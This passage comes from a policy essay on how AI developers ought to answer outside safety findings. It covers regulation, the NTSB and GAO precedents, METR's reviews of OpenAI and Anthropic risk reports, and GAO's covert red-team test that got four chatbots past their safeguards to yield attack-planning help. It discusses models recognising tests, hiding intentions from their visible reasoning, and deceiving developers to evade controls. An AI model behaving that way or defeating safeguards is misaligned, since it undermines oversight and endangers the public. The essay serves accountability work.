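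The code's firmest deadlines are for serious incidents. A developer must send the AI Office a first report within two to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates without hurting anyone would normally be at most a "near miss", which doesn't trigger these deadlines.

The **EU Cyber Resilience Act**, a 2024 law covering hardware and software products, is more explicit about reports from outsiders. Manufacturers must publish a contact address for vulnerability reports, have a coordinated disclosure policy, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Most of these duties start in December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours.

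The Act requires a company to deal with an outsider's report, but not to tell the outsider what it decided. It also covers only software that people install, along with any remote processing the software depends on, so a model available only through a website probably falls outside it. And it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which doesn't clearly include a chatbot's tendency to give out dangerous biological advice.

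California's SB 53 requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact it, but does not require the developer to reply. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, though the law does not require them to involve any.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines will rarely help a red-teamer, because most incidents the law defines involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke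 it. Members of the public can also report critical incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models may matter more. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company publicly claims that its safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons, and a credible tester then sends it proof that they don't. The company has no duty to answer the tester, but if it keeps repeating the claim without investigating the proof, it will find it harder to argue that it acted reasonably. A challenger in California therefore has good reason to quote the exact claim and keep evidence of when the developer received the challenge.

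Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of **New York's RAISE Act** in March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law requires safety plans, transparency reports and notice of safety incidents within 72 hours, but not the third-party audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These are duties to publish and notify, and they don't require a developer to reply to an outside finding that falls short of an incident.

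New York could go further later. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to write rules. It is unclear whether the office could use that power to require developers to respond.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short White House accord on AI safety. It describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* makes both the internal team and the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

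On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

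The accord therefore provides for an auditor, but not for a reply to anyone outside the company. The National Law Review adds that it sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and does not require companies to publish what auditors find. The commitments are also weakly worded. A former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly.

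The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the commitments don't appear to go much further than those frontier developers had already made. That seems right about the substance, but the dates are new, and the companies could use the January standards to set rules for handling outside reports.

### Two duties to reply that already exist

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If a coroner concludes that similar deaths could follow, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever has the power to act. Under regulations from 2013, the recipient has 56 days to reply in writing. The reply must set out what the recipient has done or plans to do, with a timetable, or explain why it plans to do nothing. The coroner can extend the deadline but can't order any particular change.

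This duty is very close to the one AI critics want, and it binds private companies. In 2022, after the inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, a London coroner sent such a report to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter.

Compliance is harder to establish. *Preventable deaths involving medicines* (France and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 coroners' reports from 2013 to 2022 and searched the judiciary's website for the replies. Because one report can go to several recipients, 1,245 replies were expected, and 630 of them (51%) were missing. The true non-response rate is probably lower, since some recipients may have sent replies that were never posted, though families and researchers couldn't see those replies either.

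The law sets no specific penalty for ignoring a coroner's report. The Chief Coroner has recently begun to name recipients who do not reply, which takes little effort and puts some pressure on large organisations that care about their reputations.

When the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, makes a recommendation to a federal agency, the head of the agency must state in writing what the agency has done in response. The statement must reach GAO and committees of Congress within 180 days of GAO's report. The agency must also send one to the appropriations committees, which decide its funding, with its next budget request. A 2019 law also requires agencies to list in their annual budget papers the public recommendations they have left open for more than a year, and to explain the delay.

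By GAO's count, agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. That figure measures action rather than replies, so it isn't directly comparable with the coroners' 51%. The most likely reason agencies do better is that they answer to people who control their money, while a coroner has usually closed the case by the time the reply is due. GAO also discusses its recommendations with agencies beforehand, which may make them easier to carry out. GAO's rule doesn't apply to private companies, so the makers of the four chatbots it tested covertly don't have to send it a statement.

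The coroners' rule is the better model for what an AI developer's reply should contain, and GAO's is the better model for making sure the developer replies. Government buyers could supply some of the financial pressure. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, notes that the 2025 paper on flaw reporting calls for governments to favour AI systems that third parties have evaluated. A purchasing department could as easily require the seller to answer outside findings.

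However, neither precedent offers much guidance on handling the volume of reports. Coroners issue several hundred reports a year, each after an official investigation, so almost none are frivolous. Reports sent to an AI developer have not been through such an investigation, so they have to be screened some other way.

### A duty in three tiers

A workable duty would ask for more as a report becomes more specific and more serious.

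| What the developer receives | What it owes | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any report | An acknowledgement with a case number, then a one-line decision such as "duplicate" or "not enough detail" | 2 business days, then 10 |
| A report above the threshold | A private answer with reasons, saying whether the company reproduced the problem and what it will do | 30 business days |
| A specific challenge to a published safety claim | A full public answer to each point, or a revised claim | 30 business days |

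The 30-day limit comes from the EU code. If a developer is allowed to delay an evaluator's publication for that long, it ought to have an answer by the end of the delay. The limit is also shorter than CERT/CC's 45 calendar days. It looks achievable for arguments about evidence, since METR received a revised version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report 20 days after the date of the original.

A developer should have to answer a report that identifies the model, gives enough evidence to check, and describes a problem that would breach one of the developer's own safety policies in a way that could cause serious harm. A reporter's lack of credentials should not count against the report, since anonymous and uninvited researchers find real flaws. But findings from government testers and appointed auditors could qualify automatically, because someone competent has already screened them.

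Challenges to published claims need a filter too, or critics could demand a public reply to any complaint by quoting a line from a risk report. The challenger should have to identify the claim, point to the gap and explain why it matters to the conclusion. METR's objections to the size of Anthropic's survey and the coarseness of its questions would meet this standard. The single miscounted response, on its own, would require only a correction. It also seems fair to limit the developer's duty to one full answer and one follow-up, so that a determined critic can't prolong the argument indefinitely.

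Developers that publish less would owe fewer full public answers. Large developers can cut back only so far, because SB 53 already requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They could still make the summaries vaguer, so a regulator would need to watch for that.

A duty to respond should be lighter for small companies. It could give them longer deadlines for private answers, much as the EU code allows them simpler ways to comply. But a small developer that publishes a strong safety claim should still have to defend it.

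### How much work it would be

No large developer publishes enough detail to calculate how much staff time responding takes, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a month and spends ten minutes acknowledging and sorting each one. A private answer with reasons, including an attempt to reproduce the problem, takes six hours. Two challenges a month dispute a published claim, and each takes 60 hours to answer in full. One employee works 140 hours a month.

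Sorting then takes about 167 hours a month and the two public answers take 120, whatever the threshold. The remaining hours depend on how many reports pass it.

| Share of reports above the threshold | Private answers a month | Hours spent on them | Total hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 120 | 407 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 50 | 300 | 587 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 600 | 887 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 300 | 1,800 | 2,087 | 14.9 |
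| 100% (no threshold) | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6,287 | 44.9 |

If each employee costs $300,000 a year, a company answering 10% of reports would spend about $1.9 million. That is under 0.4% of $500 million, the revenue at which California starts treating a developer as large. With no threshold, the company would spend about $13.5 million, or 2.7%. That wouldn't ruin a company of this size, but most of the money would go on explaining to people why their reports were wrong or trivial.

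The result depends heavily on the sorting time, and ten minutes is optimistic by curl's standards. If sorting took an hour per report, a company with 5% of reports above the threshold would need about ten people instead of four. Raising the threshold so that only 2% passed would save little more than one person, because someone still has to read a report to find out that it fails. A good form helps more than a strict threshold, since software can return incomplete reports before anyone reads them.

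A flood of machine-written reports would add less work than one might expect. If reports rose to 10,000 a month and only the same 100 deserved an answer, the company would need about 17 people at ten minutes a report. If 1,000 deserved an answer, it would need about 56. In that case, the work of writing replies would be a smaller problem than the 1,000 serious and checkable safety problems outsiders were finding every month.

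The developer would normally decide which reports pass, and it could reduce its workload by rejecting good ones. It should therefore publish how many reports it received, rejected, answered and left overdue, and let an outsider check a random sample of the rejections. The sample must be fairly large. If 5% of 1,000 reports pass, the developer rejects 950. If a checker reads 50 of those and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, or 57 wrongly rejected reports, which is more than the 50 accepted. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%, or roughly ten reports. The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire by 31 December could do this check if their contracts include it.

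## Writing a reply that outsiders can check

An adequate reply lets a sceptical reader work out what the developer now believes and check whether it is right. It needs six things:

1. The finding, fairly restated, with the exact model version. If the dispute is about an argument, the developer should quote the sentence at issue and identify the version of the document it comes from.
2. A position: accept, accept in part, dispute or decline.
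3. Reasons, with the evidence behind them.
4. What the developer has done or will do.
5. A date for each step, including the ones still to come.
6. How someone will retest the fix, and who that will be.

Restating the finding makes it easy to notice when a developer has answered an easier question. Stating the model version matters because developers often update a model without renaming it.

A reply should make clear whether the developer disputes a finding or is declining to act on it. If the developer thinks the finding is wrong, it should show why. If it accepts the finding but considers it too minor or too expensive to address, it only has to explain that. Outsiders can't tell what evidence would count against a reply like "We don't see this as a significant issue," because it could mean either.

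### A weak reply and a strong one

Suppose a mental-health charity tests an invented chatbot called Larch. It runs 100 conversations in which a user mentions suicidal thoughts, and in 23 of them Larch never gives a crisis helpline, although its developer's published policy is that it always will. The charity sends the developer its transcripts. A weak reply might read:

> We take the wellbeing of our users extremely seriously. Larch undergoes rigorous testing with leading experts, and these conversations do not reflect how most people use it. We have recently made further improvements in this area.

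Every sentence could be true. But the charity can't tell whether the developer reran the conversations, whether it accepts the figure of 23, or whether the improvements had anything to do with helplines. A strong reply would be longer and less flattering:

> Finding 114, received 3 March: Larch 2.1 omitted a crisis helpline in 23 of 100 conversations. We accept this in part. We reran your conversations and counted 19 omissions in the phone app and 2 on our website, so we dispute your statement that the fault is equally common everywhere. The app was cutting off long answers, and the helpline usually came last. On 20 March we moved it to the top, in version 2.1.4. In 400 new conversations since then, Larch has omitted it 6 times, and we don't yet know why. We will test again by 30 April and publish the count. You have free access until then to run your own tests.

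The charity can now challenge any number in the reply. It can also see that the developer tested the fix on new conversations, which matters because a fix could work on the original 100 but on few others.

The size of the retest matters too. If Larch still failed 23% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 conversations would be only about 0.5%, so 20 clean results would be good evidence of an improvement. They would be poor evidence that the problem was gone, because a tester would still see 20 clean results more than half the time if the failure rate were 3%.

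### OpenAI's answers on gpt-oss

METR's review of gpt-oss-120b is one of the few public cases in which outsiders can compare the developer's and the reviewer's accounts of how the developer responded. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve, it first trained private copies to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity. METR reviewed this method but not OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI accepted a recommendation only if it was relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

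METR classed 6 of its 17 recommendations as urgent. Its tally of what OpenAI carried out was:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones carried out | All carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Reducing the risk | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

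METR writes that OpenAI's count was nine. The model card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model, doesn't give a separate figure for METR. In it, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and a researcher, Daniel Kang, combined, and reports acting on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

One recommendation, the request for clear capability criteria, most likely explains the gap. METR marked it as only partially addressed, but in the model card OpenAI lists it as implemented because it "clarified the preparedness criteria". If both organisations classified it the same way, their totals would match. This is an inference, because neither has published the outcome of each of the 17 recommendations.

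The two sets of figures also seem to conflict in a simpler way. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only 5, but if METR marked 6 of the 12 urgent ones, the others must have marked 6. Both sets could be correct if some recommendations overlapped and OpenAI counted each shared one once. A recommendation that METR considered routine could then count as urgent because another reviewer had marked it urgent. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted.

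OpenAI describes ten implemented items and explains why it rejected three urgent ones. For example, one reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, from its capability thresholds because the test covers real-world risk imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA picked up something its other tests missed, and that removing it would leave a major gap. This is a good way to reject a recommendation because a biologist could examine the other tests and dispute the claim.

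OpenAI didn't act on 11 recommendations and gave no public reason for eight of them. It did privately give METR reasons for the METR recommendations it turned down.

A count of adopted recommendations also may not show how fully the developer adopted each one. METR asked for graphs showing how results in biology and cybersecurity improved as the model got more computing time per question. OpenAI lists graphs for both fields in the model card. METR found them for only one evaluation in the accompanying paper, but still counted the recommendation as carried out. METR may have been a little generous to OpenAI on that item.

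### The thresholds nobody outside could see

The request for clear criteria mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR wanted to know whether a model had to beat the experts on all four to count as highly capable, or whether OpenAI's staff could reach their own view whatever the scores. The ProtocolQA result alone would have kept o3 out of that category under the first rule, but would have mattered much less under the second.

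OpenAI first cited a "holistic process", which was consistent with its published safety framework, but it didn't tell METR what result would have changed the decision. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI pointed to undisclosed thresholds that it called "pre-registered", meaning fixed in advance, but it didn't explain how it had registered them.

Both answers may be true, since fixed numbers can be part of a broader judgement, but the second made the first look incomplete. It also left readers not knowing what OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" for high capability are, even though OpenAI says in the model card that the standard version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach them.

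As a compromise, METR proposed that OpenAI could update its thresholds regularly, provided it showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation. Reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements could confirm that a threshold existed and that the company hadn't moved it after seeing the results. OpenAI seems to have little to lose by this, since it had already shown the same reviewers details of its training data.

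The reference that OpenAI asked METR to remove, to a confidential draft of OpenAI's paper, also concerned this item. METR had compared the draft with the published version to show how OpenAI followed up on the request. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost the best evidence of OpenAI's response on the point where the two sides disagreed most.

### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's exchanges with METR have gone on longer, and they show which kinds of criticism change a developer's argument. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

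| Date of review | Subject | METR's view of the conclusion | A main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that risk was very low | The models might hide bad aims, or recognise tests |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible | The model might recognise tests, and evidence on the limits of its abilities was thin |
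| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 | Agreed that risk was very low, using other evidence | The staff survey was weak, and Anthropic ignored partial automation |
| 20 October 2026 | Misaligned behaviour, August report | Agreed that risk was low | Anthropic's method |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Agreed that risk was low | Models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

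The first review covered *sabotage*, which here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. The most useful part of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an appendix on how METR checked what Anthropic told it. METR wrote down the assumptions its assessment depended on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one, with an explanation.

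One assumption was that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its visible reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning without removing the intentions. Anthropic first indicated that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

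The first question was direct, and Anthropic appears to have answered it directly and in good faith, but it took a second question to find the mistake. That is a strong reason to allow at least one round of follow-up, and to ask for the evidence behind a "yes" as well as a "no".

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, but the method is good and requires very little from the developer.

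By the final version, METR's list of issues had shrunk from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant. Some issues on the final list were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

### Two versions of each review

In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the later version, notes that Anthropic resolved or reduced some issues in private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks used to train models, for signs that they rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments and that people had then done a basic check of those. METR reduced that issue from significant to minor.

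In another message, Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Both reactions seem right, since a candid reply can settle the point at issue and still lower a reader's confidence in the rest of the report.

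The May review dealt with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic would have had the same result to support a claim of "very low" risk.

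Five employees first answered differently. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, which was the miscount METR had noticed.

METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to reflect two changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would explain that one participant had never directly answered, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, because leaving it out slightly overstated the result. METR therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor one, leaving four significant issues and three minor ones, including the missing lower options and the small sample.

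Both expected changes were easy to make. The remaining criticisms required a new survey or a new argument, and METR didn't expect this revision to include either. A developer that corrects only its wording has answered some of the criticism, but readers should check which criticisms it left unanswered before calling the reply adequate.

METR published both its original review and the updated one, and recommends reading the original because it covers the report as METR received it. If METR had published only the updated review, the public record would have lost both Anthropic's mistake and the evidence that outside review had caught it. If it had published only the original, people reading the corrected report would have seen METR criticize an error that was no longer there. The weakness of this approach is that METR wrote the updated review before seeing the final public text, though it promised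 a further review if changes in that text materially affected its opinions.

METR based its agreement with the conclusion on its own evaluations and on the months in which people had used Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it was automating dangerous research. Most of the evidence from use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and a developer needs an argument that works on the day of release.

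### The same criticisms in August

In both sabotage reviews, METR again raised the worry that a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere if it can tell that it is being tested. METR called this a significant issue in October 2025, and it was part of METR's primary disagreement with Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic had therefore accepted the criticism as a weakness in its argument, which is more candid than disputing it but does not remove the weakness.

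Anthropic responded more fully to the complaint that it had ignored partial automation. METR had argued in May that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the new threshold is met when AI speeds up Anthropic's work enough to fit two years of progress into one. The new threshold measures the speedup that METR thought the February report had missed, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

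The next dispute was whether Anthropic's models had reached the threshold. Anthropic wrote in August that it did not believe they had, but METR thought in November that the mid-July models plausibly had. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim as part of its assessment of AI research acceleration at the company, for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold applies in either case, so Anthropic conceded the practical point. But METR's finding was about the July models, so a statement about future ones doesn't address it.

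The October review of the section on misaligned behaviour is weaker evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises the review in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low, and that description would fit all five reviews fairly well.

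That record could mean that the risk was low each time but Anthropic kept making weak arguments for that conclusion, or that reviewers who depend on a developer's cooperation find it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion. The first explanation is more likely for 2025 and early 2026, because METR had its own measurements of the models and nothing dramatic happened after their release. It will become harder to rely on as the models improve, because reviewers can't use a weak argument to tell when its conclusion stops being true.

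### Common evasions

A developer can evade a finding without writing anything false, and often without meaning to. The most common way is probably to answer a different question, such as by insisting that a model is safe when the critic disputed only the evidence for that. Readers can usually see this when the original finding and the reply are side by side.

Some replies depend on a standard that only the developer can see, such as OpenAI's "holistic process" or its undisclosed thresholds. Outsiders can ask the developer what result would have led to the opposite decision. If the developer can't or won't say, they can't check the reply. Confidentiality may justify hiding the standard from the public, but the developer could still show it to a reviewer.

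Vague agreement is harder to spot because it sounds generous. Sam McCandlish's public reply to METR in November, reproduced by ETV Bharat, includes the line "Many of their conclusions match my own." He accepts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to say exactly how much, which was METR's main question. He also promises a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis. That is a better response than the agreement because people can check whether the report appears and which conclusions it accepts.

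Totals can also hide which recommendations a developer acted on. A developer that reports acting on 11 of 22 may have picked the 11 easiest. Readers need to know what each recommendation was, how urgent it was, and why the developer rejected the ones it did. OpenAI supplied much of this, so outsiders can tell that its account differs from METR's.

Developers sometimes reply that a newer model has made the finding obsolete. That may be true, but they should be able to show the new model's result on the old test. A missing result suggests that nobody ran the test or that the result was bad. "We are looking into it" is a good first reply, but it should include a date for a fuller reply, since otherwise the developer may never follow up.

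Critics also call replies evasive when they are merely brief or unwelcome. A two-line reply that disputes a finding and links to the data is adequate, even if the critic reads the data and still disagrees.

### Grading the reply and checking the fix

Developers often promise future action in a reply, so someone has to check later whether they followed through. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this kind of checking for decades. It investigates transport accidents and sends safety recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators. It can't force anyone to adopt them, but it grades each response and publishes the grade.

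By law, the US Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It must state whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse, and give reasons for refusing any of it. The NTSB then gives the recommendation a status and updates that status as further letters arrive. It grades private companies' responses the same way, although the law doesn't apply to them.

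| NTSB status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | The recipient has not yet replied |
| Open, acceptable response | The plan is good but unfinished |
| Open, acceptable alternate response | A different plan would achieve the same aim |
| Open, unacceptable response | The plan falls short, and the board is still pressing |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked |
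| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient solved the problem another way |
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board asked |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient did not do enough, and the board has stopped pressing |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board that it need not act |

The board also closes recommendations that newer ones have replaced or that no longer apply.

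Two features of the NTSB's scale would suit AI especially well. The NTSB grades the plan separately from the finished work, so promising a fix doesn't count as making one. It can also acknowledge that the recipient was right, which gives a developer some reason to argue its case properly instead of agreeing to everything and doing little. On this scale, OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds would probably count as an open, unacceptable response. Its decision to keep ProtocolQA could count as "reconsidered" if the reviewer who wanted it dropped found the explanation convincing.

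The NTSB has long reported that recipients act acceptably on somewhat more than 80% of its recommendations. By METR's count, OpenAI's equivalent figure for gpt-oss was 47%, or 83% for urgent recommendations. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because it had weeks to respond, while NTSB recipients often take years. The NTSB's figure also excludes recommendations that are still open, and it would rise if the board asked for less. Acceptance rates are therefore a poor way to rank developers, though a sudden fall in one developer's rate would be worth investigating.

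AI developers would need a rule for what happens to a finding when they replace the model. An aircraft part may stay in service for decades, but a developer can retire a model within months of a finding. If retiring the model closed the finding, a developer could wait out most criticism by releasing new models on schedule. The finding should instead pass to the next model and stay open until someone retests it there. METR's concern about models recognising tests has already outlasted several of Anthropic's models.

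A public tracker could be a table listing the finding, the date, the model, the developer's position, the challenger's grade and the date of the next test. It could leave out the details of dangerous findings, as Project Zero's list of unfixed software flaws does. The developer could host the tracker but should not be the only one grading its responses. OpenAI's count of nine and METR's count of eight differ only on the request for thresholds. A table with both grades would have shown that request as open until OpenAI disclosed the thresholds or persuaded METR that it didn't need to.

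## Giving the developer a chance to rebut

A rebuttal stage gives the developer a fixed time to read a draft and object to it, after which the evaluator publishes what it still believes. OpenAI and METR each read the other's text before publishing, so outsiders can see exactly where they disagree about gpt-oss. Developers and critics rarely handle disagreements this well. Some researchers publish without warning, and some contracts let a developer block or change what the evaluator writes.

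### The order of events

1. **Notice.** The evaluator tells the developer that a report is coming, which model versions it covers and when the draft will arrive. If the tests are covert, notice waits until they are over.
2. **Draft.** The evaluator sends the full draft. If parts of it concern other companies, it sends only the extracts that criticise this one. Either way, it includes enough evidence for the developer to reproduce the result.
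3. **Comment period.** The developer has a fixed number of days, which it knows in advance. It can get one extension if it shows that more time would make the report more accurate.
4. **Corrections.** The evaluator fixes its errors and lists what it changed because of the comments.
5. **Answers.** The evaluator responds in writing to each objection it did not accept.
6. **Publication.** The report, the developer's comments in its own words and the evaluator's answers come out together. If the developer sent no comments, the evaluator says so and gives the date on which it sent the draft.

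Ten business days seems about right for a developer to respond to a report on one model. METR gives developers a week with its courtesy drafts, which is tight if engineers have to rerun a test. The EU code's limit of 30 business days on delaying publication is a sensible maximum for long or technical reports.

### Facts, judgements and vetoes

If METR had been wrong about the miscounted response in Anthropic's survey, Anthropic could have proved it by producing the response. Anthropic could also have argued against METR's view that the survey was too small, but it couldn't have disproved that view the same way.

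An evaluator has to correct any factual error that the developer proves. If the developer disputes a judgement, the evaluator owes it a reasoned answer but can leave the judgement as it is. Some objections could be either. When a developer calls a draft "misleading without context", it may mean that a number is missing or only that it dislikes the tone. In practice, the evaluator can treat a dispute as factual if a document or a rerun of the test could settle it.

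A developer has a veto if it can block publication until the evaluator changes its mind. Vetoes usually come from contracts, but a comment stage with no deadline can also become one, because the developer can keep sending objections until the evaluator runs out of time or money.

### How GAO collects comments

GAO writes the US government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, and follows them in its own audits. The standards require auditors to obtain and report the views of the officials responsible for whatever they audited, including any corrective action the officials plan. Auditors prefer written comments, which they print or summarise. If officials comment only orally, the auditors write a summary and ask the officials to check it.

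When the audited body's comments contradict the draft, the auditors must assess them. If an objection is valid and supported by good evidence, they change the report. Otherwise, they explain in the report why they disagree. If no comments arrive within a reasonable time, the auditors may publish without them but must state that the audited body provided none.

Federal law makes it hard for agencies to delay a GAO report. GAO normally gives an agency 7 to 30 days to comment, and can allow more only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. An agency that misses the deadline cannot hold up the report. GAO must also disclose any significant change it made to a finding because of an agency's comments, and explain why. This disclosure rule would suit AI evaluators well, because readers could tell whether an evaluator had corrected an error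 or given in to the developer.

GAO also records each agency's position on its recommendations. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, all four agencies concerned agreed with all the recommendations. In an earlier GAO review of how 19 agencies managed AI, ten agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position and one disagreed. The remaining body, the White House budget office, accepted one recommendation and rejected another because it had recently acted on the issue. GAO stood by both. In a November 2026 review of network security, 13 agencies agreed and four neither agreed nor disagreed, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Recording "neither" is useful because it shows which agencies replied without taking a position.

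An organisation can still get a hearing after a covert test. In *Investigative Operations* (2007), GAO told Congress that after such a test its investigators hold a "corrective action briefing", where they tell the organisation about the operation, share the results and, if necessary, suggest remedies.

### The covert test of four chatbots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, is the best recent example of developers replying to a government red-team finding. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two of them to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to a scenario about economic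 harm from an attack on the electrical grid.

GAO tested the consumer versions available in spring 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. GAO calls them Platforms A to D in its detailed results without identifying which is which, and it also withheld its prompts.

The safeguards on all four platforms responded by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. Investigators still got past them every time, and in under 12 hours each platform supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable", though they contained errors, including inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*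 (2026). GAO assessed whether the information could help with planning and did not claim that an attack would have succeeded.

Anonymising the results makes it harder for anyone to copy the tests, but it also weakens the companies' replies. A company can't publicly contest the result for Platform C without revealing that it is Platform C, and readers can't match any company's explanation to a particular result.

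### What the companies wrote back

All four companies sent letters, which GAO printed. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that each company said its product had improved since the tests.

Google's letter was the most general. The company said it took the work "very seriously", described its checks before launch, and cited a policy that forbids users from generating dangerous content. It said it expects users to follow that policy, but the report was about people who don't.

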